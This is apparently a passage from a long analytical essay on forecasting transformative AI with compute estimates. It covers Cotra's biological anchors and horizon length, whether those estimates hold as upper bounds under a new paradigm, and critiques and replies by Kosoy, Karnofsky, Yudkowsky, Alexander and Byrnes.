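Horizon length matters most, because it multiplies everything else and no one has measured it. Cotra takes long horizons seriously because she thinks a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Ordinary training is far less efficient. AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of play, while a professional needs a few. She therefore expected developers to use meta-learning, in which slow, ordinary training produces a model that learns quickly. Developers have to let two models learn something to tell which learns better, so if the skill takes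 months to learn, each data point may take months. Evolution involved the same delay, because natural selection acted on brains over whole generations.

Her video-game example shows the cost. A model with 3 × 10^9 parameters, running at 10^11 FLOP per second with a horizon of one hour, needs

3,600 × 10^11 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

That was about $200 million at 2020 prices, for a network smaller than a mouse's brain.

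Cotra also lists several ways to shorten the horizon, which therefore depends partly on how a model is trained. People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing their teeth. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and string them together, which is close to what reasoning models now do. Skills may also carry over from short problems to long ones, or the long-horizon part may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, beat strong human players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty. She thought developers were more likely to have mastered such techniques by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and that a more accurate model would shift probability towards shorter horizons over time.

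Most training mixes short and long lessons, and the average horizon is very sensitive to the mixture. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed share of the data goes to one-second skills, the same share of what remains goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. Lowering that share from 80% to 20% raises the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and the compute requirement by five orders of magnitude.

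Reinforcement learning on long tasks adds long, compute-intensive data points to training. Training budgets limit how much this can have raised the effective horizon so far. The effective horizon is the total experience divided by the number of data points, so if pretraining supplies nearly all the data points and reinforcement learning adds a few long ones, the horizon grows in proportion to total compute. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, where reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, the horizon would have grown by 3.75%. If the two stages used equal compute, it would double. Raising it 3,000-fold, from the short-horizon median to the medium-horizon one, would require reinforcement learning to use 99.97% of all training compute.

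That could still happen. Developers choose the split for the models they can build now, and a transformative model may need far more training on long tasks. If 1% of its data points had to be day-long tasks, the effective horizon would be about 860 seconds and the compute requirement about 9 × 10^32 FLOP. Almost all of that compute would go to the day-long tasks.

In his 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander tries to settle which horizon length is right using METR's measurements of task length. Models had long since mastered tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day, so he considers the seconds anchor ruled out. He also thinks a horizon of years is unlikely, because most projects can be split into shorter pieces. He cites a guess by the AI Futures team that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to begin seriously improving itself. If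 that were an effective horizon, a value of one month would put the compute requirement at about 3 × 10^36 FLOP.

But the length of a task is different from the amount of experience behind each learning signal. Models trained mostly to predict the next token can now work for hours, which is evidence that short-horizon training carries over to long tasks. METR's results therefore favour the seconds anchor, if anything. They are weaker evidence about Cotra's main worry, because a task of a few hours does not test whether a model can learn an unfamiliar profession over several months.

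Alexander also points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so a forecast that uses only the medium-horizon brain anchor (hours to days) has almost the same median date. This holds for the original weights, but a forecaster who became convinced that short horizons suffice would lower the medium-horizon requirement 3,000-fold. That would bring the date forward by about three and a half years if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and by more than six years if it grows 3.6-fold.

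### Kosoy's objection

All these recalculations keep the formula and change its inputs. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, asked why the formula should apply to future algorithms at all. She raised this in the comments on an essay by Yudkowsky, in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten partly reproduces. Carl Shulman had argued there that hardware accounts for more of AI's progress than human research effort does. Kosoy asked whether that meant old methods could match new ones with a reasonable amount of extra compute, and whether ELIZA-style chatbots, which reply from simple scripts, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale.

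Mark Xu answered that every algorithm improves with compute over some range, after which returns diminish steeply. A new algorithm does only somewhat better than an old one within the old one's range, and its main benefit is that it keeps improving beyond that range. If researchers usually find a suitable algorithm soon after the compute for it becomes available, the relation between compute and ability could stay smooth while the algorithms change. Gundlach and colleagues' later comparison of the LSTM and the transformer is fairly consistent with this view, since the gap between them was small in small models and widened with scale.

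Kosoy found it suspicious that one smooth relation should hold across very different algorithms. She argued that even if it does, it does not justify the neural-network anchors, because they depend on how much data one family of algorithms needs for a network of a given size. If that family reaches diminishing returns, developers will switch to another, and the compute it needs may depend on the number of parameters in a completely different way.

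Xu replied by stating the requirement in 2020 FLOP and converting later FLOP at a rate that improves predictably. Kosoy objected that the conversion is meaningless if no feasible amount of compute would let a 2020 algorithm do the job. Another commenter thought 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough with 2020 methods, and said that Cotra put the chance at 50%. If 10^35 FLOP would be enough, the conversion has a definite meaning. But the commenter agreed that the neural-network anchors deserve less weight than Cotra gives them.

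Paul Christiano gave figures from chess that support both sides. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about 50 times less compute than the winner, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000. By this measure, software matters less than hardware. But if the goal is to match 2015 play, software looks far more important, because the old programs basically cannot reach that level on any hardware. Charlie Steiner added that advances in software might change the hardware needed for human-level AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and much less predictably than advances in chips.

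Transformative AI resembles the second chess comparison, because it is beyond anything existing methods have achieved. Kosoy is therefore right that nothing guarantees the formula. Whether it misleads in practice depends on where the methods of 2020 and their close descendants stop improving, and no such limit has appeared in the past six years of scaling. In a comment under *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, Lin makes the related point that the brain may owe its abilities to some "special sauce" beyond raw computation, and that people who think there is a lot of it have little reason to be persuaded by Cotra's numbers.

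### Without the transformer

If a different neural network replaced the transformer but developers still trained it by gradient descent on enormous datasets, most of the brain-based estimate would still apply, with adjustments. A forecaster could calculate the new ratio of compute to parameters from the design and measure how data requirements scale in small training runs. They would also have to reassess the allowance for the quality of current designs. It is reasonable to call the estimate architecture-agnostic to that extent, and the corrections would probably be smaller than the uncertainty about the brain.

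A different kind of learning would undermine these estimates much more. The data rule and the horizon both describe systems that learn from a very large number of small corrections, so neither would apply to a system that learned another way. That would leave only the brain's speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second and the raw totals of 10^24 FLOP for a lifetime and 10^41 for evolution. The speed is a rough guide to how much compute a human-level system needs to run, if its design is about as efficient as the brain's, but it does not show how much compute training would take. A model that ran at 10^16 FLOP per second and needed only a human lifetime of experience would take 10^25 FLOP to train. That is a million times less than the short-horizon median and ten trillion times less than the long-horizon median for a model of the same speed.

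## Whether the estimates survive a new paradigm as upper bounds

The best defence of both kinds of estimate against a paradigm change is that they would still hold as upper bounds. Developers will adopt a new method only if it is better, and the old one remains available if the new one disappoints, so a change can lower the compute requirement but never raise it. If a new kind of learner needed only 10^25 FLOP, a forecast that 10^31 would be enough would still be right.

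### How the bound works

Let R_old be the compute that today's methods would need to reach transformative AI, and R_new the compute that some future method would need. A developer can choose either, so

requirement = min(R_old, R_new) ≤ R_old

The upper bound holds whatever the new method turns out to be. The same reasoning applies to probabilities. If transformers have a 70% chance of producing transformative AI with 10^35 FLOP, then the chance that some method can do so with that much compute is at least 70%.

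A bound on the date also assumes that somebody keeps scaling up the old method. Companies might switch to a design that is cheaper to run, or better at current budgets, and find out years later that it does worse at the scale needed for transformative AI.

Cotra argued in her report that by the time one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody will plausibly have taken that route or a cheaper one. But she also saw reasons why her estimates might be too optimistic, and Astral Codex Ten describes her final position as a compromise that treats them as central estimates. Barnett and Besiroglu, by contrast, present their result as an upper bound.

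The best-known top-down numbers, however, are lower than the bound. Epoch AI thought the bound was unlikely to exceed the true requirement by more than a few orders of magnitude, provided that models trained to predict the next token remain the dominant approach. It therefore scaled its distribution down, reducing the 3 × 10^34 FLOP in the earlier example to about 5 × 10^31. Barnett's 10^32 includes a similar reduction. The upper-bound argument applies only to the figures before these reductions.

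In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett gave 10^40 FLOP as a reasonable hard upper bound and 10^30 to 10^35 as his central range, using 2022 algorithms. He based these estimates on how long a text Chinchilla could write coherently. Someone who thinks it could write a coherent tweet but not a short blog post would set the judge's slowdown, meaning how many times as much text the judge needs as an ideal judge, between 10 and 50, then follow the matching curve out to the length of a scientific paper. Even the upper bound could still be too low, because under the published Hoffmann scaling law, a slowdown below about 3.6 would put the requirement for 10,000 tokens above 10^40 FLOP.

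The bound rests on four premises:

1. The old method would reach the goal with some finite amount of compute.
2. Developers could obtain that compute, along with the money and data to use it.
3. The goal in the calculation is the goal that matters.
4. The fitted curve holds all the way to the target.

### Whether the old method gets there at all

If transformers can never reach the goal, R_old is infinite. The inequality is still true, but it gives no finite upper bound on the requirement. The requirement then depends entirely on R_new, and the old scaling curve contains no information about R_new.

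The Direct Approach assumes that scaling will succeed, because it treats a large enough transformer's loss as coming arbitrarily close to the entropy of human text. The neural-network anchors rest on the weaker assumption that gradient descent can find a transformative model of roughly brain size. Cotra stated this as a condition of her argument.

The evolution anchor is the strongest candidate for an upper bound that survives a new paradigm, since natural selection did produce human intelligence. But its 10^41 FLOP would cost about 2.5 × 10^23 dollars at 2023 prices, some two billion times the world's yearly output, which makes it a much less useful bound than those with less safe premises.

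Scott Alexander illustrates how an upper bound can be useless in his 2022 review for Astral Codex Ten. He imagines a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon. The scientist extrapolates from how ships had grown up to 1858 and predicts that they will reach that size in 2052. The scientist could defend the method as giving an upper bound, because people could reach space by standing such a ship on its end and climbing it.

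Compute is a better measure than the length of a ship, because AI does improve when developers use more compute. Alexander points out that with unlimited compute, one could rerun evolution or play Go by searching every possible game. Some crude method would therefore work with a finite amount of compute, and its relevance to a forecast depends on whether anyone could ever pay for that much.

### Money and text

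At 2023 prices, 10^32 FLOP would cost about $250 trillion, more than twice gross world product. A developer with 1% of world output to spend would need hardware about 200 times cheaper. If FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, hardware would become that cheap by about 2042, and the developer could then afford 10^32 FLOP even if algorithms had not improved. The unreduced figure of 3 × 10^34 would be affordable around 2063, and 10^40 after 2100.

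These dates are useful because they do not require anyone to keep improving the old method, though they assume that hardware will keep getting cheaper for decades. Supply has grown quickly so far, and in November 2026 Epoch AI reported that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. But in 9% of the simulated runs of its interactive model, supply did not reach the requirement by 2100.

The supply of text is the harder problem. If a developer trains a transformer of unlimited size on 36 trillion tokens, as many as some recent hybrids were trained on, the size term in the Hoffmann formula vanishes but the data term B/D^β remains. The table uses the judge who needs 50 times as much text as the ideal judge and wants 90% confidence.

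| Fit | Reducible loss left | Text the judge needs to detect the model | Fresh tokens needed to pass for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.066 nats | 1,700 tokens | 2 × 10^16 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.023 nats | 4,800 tokens | 3 × 10^14 |

With this much text, no amount of compute is enough to reach the 10,000-token target. The developer would need more than seven times as much text under the corrected fit and about 600 times as much under the published one. Repeated passes, machine-written text and video might make up the shortfall, but the formula describes new tokens from a single source, so a forecaster cannot use it to predict how well they would work.

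Improvements that reduce the compute a model needs can worsen the shortage of training data. *Slowdown After 2028* draws on measurements from January 2025 to argue that mixture-of-experts models need less compute but more data than ordinary transformers to reach the same quality. A forecaster who counts only the reduction in compute will think transformative AI is closer than it is.

The short-horizon version of the biological anchors requires about 10^14 data points, roughly three times those 36 trillion tokens, or 6 × 10^15 after the Chinchilla correction. The long-horizon version requires the same 10^14 data points, but each contains about a year of experience. Eight billion people would take more than 12,000 years to accumulate that much experience, so it would have to be simulated, and nobody has shown how to simulate a year of useful work.

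Limited data could therefore make both bounds unreliable in the situation where a new paradigm would help most. A method that learned from far less text would reach the goal while transformers were stuck, but we could not estimate its compute use from the old curve.

### A curve that flattens early

If the loss curve flattens slightly, leaving its floor just a few hundredths of a nat too high, the Direct Approach's target is out of reach. The biological anchors do not specify a loss, so a flattening of that size might not affect them. But they also lack intermediate milestones, so a forecaster might not notice that a brain-sized network would fall short until someone had trained one.

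Reinforcement learning could have its own ceiling, since a base model may catch up with the trained one when both get hundreds of attempts at each problem. *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that the score at which they meet might be the most that further reinforcement learning can achieve. That would be a severe limit, because base models are still not very reliable on many important tasks, even with 400 attempts. Cheng and colleagues' planning results are evidence against such a ceiling on every task, since the trained model solved problems that the base model missed in 1,024 attempts.

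### Whether the goal is the right one

A commenter on Barnett's post objected that most science requires observing the world, so a model that learns only from text might stop improving at a point that experiments would help it get past. The commenter added that a model that ran experiments might follow a different scaling law. Barnett agreed that science takes more than thinking well. He said he had assumed without argument that transformative AI follows once AI can reason reliably over long sequences, and that he found this assumption questionable.

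The Direct Approach therefore bounds the compute needed for an AI that can write convincing scientific papers. It bounds the compute needed for transformative AI only if such a writer would transform the economy. Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on the world, which avoids this mismatch, but she then had to assume that a well-trained network about the size of a brain would have that effect.

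### Karnofsky on bounding

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy when Cotra's report came out, accepts most of these weaknesses and still defends the report. He writes in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method "acts as if" developers will train one model by brute-force trial and error, which he thinks they almost certainly won't do. He expects many narrower systems to spread through the economy and gradually take on broader work, until some combination of them automates enough of science. He contrasts the report with a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature, because Cotra left out several obvious influences on AI timelines, such as the difficulty of building training environments.

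He uses the report to judge which dates would surprise him.

| Year | What compute could buy, on the report's projections | Karnofsky's probability of transformative AI by then | Range he finds reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | Training runs for the more optimistic anchors | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | Long-horizon training of a model ten times the size of a brain | 50% | 25% to 75% |
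| 2100 | As much computation as all animal brains in history | Two thirds | One third to 90% |

The bound is loose, because Karnofsky leaves a one-in-three chance that transformative AI will not have arrived even when as much computation as evolution used can be bought. He would be mildly surprised if it arrived after 2060. On most topics he would translate that into a 60% to 65% chance of arrival by then, but he lowers the figure here because he thinks a claim this large carries a burden of proof.

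Besides compute, his argument counts on 40 years of better algorithms, new data and possible breakthroughs, so he relies on R_new as well as R_old. This makes his bound more robust than the inequality alone, since a failure of transformers would not refute it. It also means that faster growth in compute does not bring his dates forward by the same amount. If developers reach his 2060 level of compute in the 2030s, they will have had far less time to make the other advances.

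### Yudkowsky's critique

Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the brain-based numbers should not influence a forecast at all. He makes the argument through an invented dialogue with earlier forecasters and a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy. He starts with Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's speed at 10^13 operations per second and projected that a supercomputer would match it by 2010. The hardware arrived in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

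Yudkowsky thinks the arrival date of transformative AI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute they need at a given level of knowledge. He thinks only the growth of available compute is easy to extrapolate. He compares the brain-based method to noting that a brain runs on 20 watts and expecting AI once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He considers that forecast worthless because AI and brains use energy so differently, and he expects them to use computation just as differently.

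He argues that treating new paradigms as steady algorithmic progress does not work either. If Cotra's halving time of two to three years had applied in the past, developers could have matched GPT-2 with pre-2017 methods and only about twice the compute. Later evidence supports him on this point, as Gundlach and colleagues put the LSTM's disadvantage at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels.

He also claimed that the resulting dates are predictably too late, because the compute needed by the most efficient known method keeps falling as knowledge accumulates and researchers look for better methods. In 1960 that method might have been to rerun evolution, which he put at 10^43 operations. Gradient descent cut that by about ten orders of magnitude, and he expected further reductions towards the compute needed to run a single brain.

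Yudkowsky claims that the Open Philanthropy calculation tells us very little and that its dates are too late, and these claims are in tension. If the calculation describes a route that works, it gives an upper bound and is therefore informative. If it does not, nobody can say that it errs on the late side. Yudkowsky has the Open Philanthropy character raise this objection, and he concedes that there is "some justice to that". He answers that he believes on other grounds that the dates are too late.

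He answered the upper-bound argument itself by saying that the architecture probably would not work. He suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to brain size, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level one would expect of GPT-4. OpenAI's nearly flat losses before 2026 looked much like such a plateau, but capability kept rising and the loss then fell again. Nobody has trained the exact design he described at brain size, but its close descendants have gone well past the level he named. He also doubted that mixture-of-experts models were promising, though he added that he would not have mentioned them if he had thought otherwise.

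### The replies

Karnofsky responded to the comparison with watts in remarks that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He would take an estimate based on power seriously if AI improved systematically as it used more power, had begun to show insect-like abilities when using about as much power as an insect, and no better measure were available. Computation meets similar conditions. He also thought Yudkowsky overstated how soon a new paradigm would take over, because deep learning had produced most breakthroughs for nearly a decade and the frequent changes of approach before 2012 probably reflected a lack of progress.

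Alexander was most persuaded by Yudkowsky's points that brains may be the wrong reference and that paradigm shifts are more realistic than smooth progress, but he thought they mostly added uncertainty in both directions. Deep learning may be unable to produce human-level AI, and the insight needed to replace it could take decades. The next paradigm may also use more compute, just as deep learning uses far more than Moravec imagined. Yudkowsky's main example, Moravec's forecast, was too early, but Yudkowsky was predicting an error in the opposite direction.

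Moravec's forecast is a weaker example than either of them suggests. In his book, Moravec expected a humanlike computer for $1,000 only by 2030, and some readers think he forecast human-level machines for around that date. On that reading, he may turn out to be roughly right.

In 2022, Alexander was impressed by Cotra's evidence that natural and artificial designs usually differ by only a few orders of magnitude, and by Carl Shulman's view that researchers find the right paradigm once they have the compute to experiment with it. His verdict was still lukewarm: "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it".

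If Shulman's view, which resembles Mark Xu's reply to Kosoy, is right, the estimates would still hold as upper bounds even if transformers stalled. But the evidence for it is a historical pattern, which is of little use for predicting how long the next wait would be.

Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were too late, but his reason has less support, because ordinary improvements to existing methods were enough to explain most of the error.

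### A brain-like algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, expects a different route and has quantified part of it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains his picture of the brain as two interacting systems. A learning subsystem starts with little knowledge and learns from experience over a lifetime. An evolved steering subsystem supplies the innate drives and rewards that guide this learning. If he is right, engineers could in principle write a similar learning algorithm and let it learn without repeating evolution or training on a large part of the internet.

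*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that the brain's computation is a good upper bound on the compute needed to run a human-level system. It revises Carlsmith's range for synaptic events down to between 10^13 and 10^14 a second, and calls 10^14 FLOP per second, about the speed of one high-end gaming graphics card, "a very conservative upper bound". A commenter accepted the count of synaptic events but objected that they are sparse and that such chips run neural circuits very differently from brains. A real system might therefore use only a small part of the card's rated speed.

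Yudkowsky would go lower still. He is confident that a skilled designer could match a human mind with less computation than a brain uses, because a fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is often impossible. In one second, a neuron fires at most a few hundred times, while a chip can perform a billion operations in sequence.

The figure of 10^14 is a running speed, in FLOP per second. Over a billion seconds, or 32 years of learning, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. This is a third of the compute used to train GPT-3 and a hundred-thousandth of Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor. That much compute would cost about $250,000 at 2023 prices. Even a thousand failed full-length attempts would bring the total to only 10^26 FLOP.

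Time could be a tighter limit than compute. In *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, Byrnes imagines ten copies of a model that spend an hour learning different things, one by reading about trucks and another by watching a baking show. It is unclear whether anyone could merge what they learned into one model. As a worst case, he assumes this is impossible, so a single copy has to go through all its experience in order. It would then need to run 32 times faster than a person to finish in a year. Total FLOP would stay the same, but more chips would help only if they sped up that one copy.

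This argument uses the brain as proof of what is possible, but it doesn't establish when developers will achieve it. If 10^23 FLOP is enough, developers have had the compute since 2020 and lack only the algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes recalls the once-common scenario in which a small team with very little compute builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days or months. One counterargument is that somebody would already have found such a powerful method. Byrnes grants that very profitable technologies rarely arrive so long after they become possible, but cites wheeled suitcases as an exception.

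### Why one event supports opposite dates

Sceptics of the current paradigm also expect a break with transformers, but conclude that transformative AI is further away. In early 2026 most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and according to Astral Codex Ten the later dates were held mainly by people who expect today's methods to fail. Byrnes partly agrees with the sceptics. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he argues that current language models are not AGI and that attention to benchmarks hides large gaps in their ability to plan and carry out long tasks on their own.

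| View | Compute needed with transformers | Compute needed with a new method | Effect of a break on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-bound argument | Finite, perhaps 10^32 to 10^35 FLOP | Unknown, and relevant only if lower | Earlier or no change |
| Byrnes | Possibly infinite | As little as 10^23 FLOP | Could come suddenly, once someone finds the algorithm |
| Sceptics | Infinite, or out of reach | Unknown | Later, because progress has to wait for it |

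The disagreement comes from two different claims about a new paradigm. One is that a better method than transformers will become available, which can only make the expected date of transformative AI earlier. The other is that transformative AI requires a better method, which makes the date later for anyone who had expected transformers to be enough.

Suppose, for illustration, that from 2026 researchers have a 5% chance each year of finding a method that needs little enough compute to produce transformative AI immediately. If transformers would get there in 2035 anyway, the new method has a 37% chance of arriving first, and 2035 is the latest possible date. If transformers can never get there, the median date is about 2040, and there is a 21% chance that transformative AI still hasn't arrived by 2056. The chance of a discovery is the same in both cases, so the later dates come entirely from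 losing transformers as a fallback.
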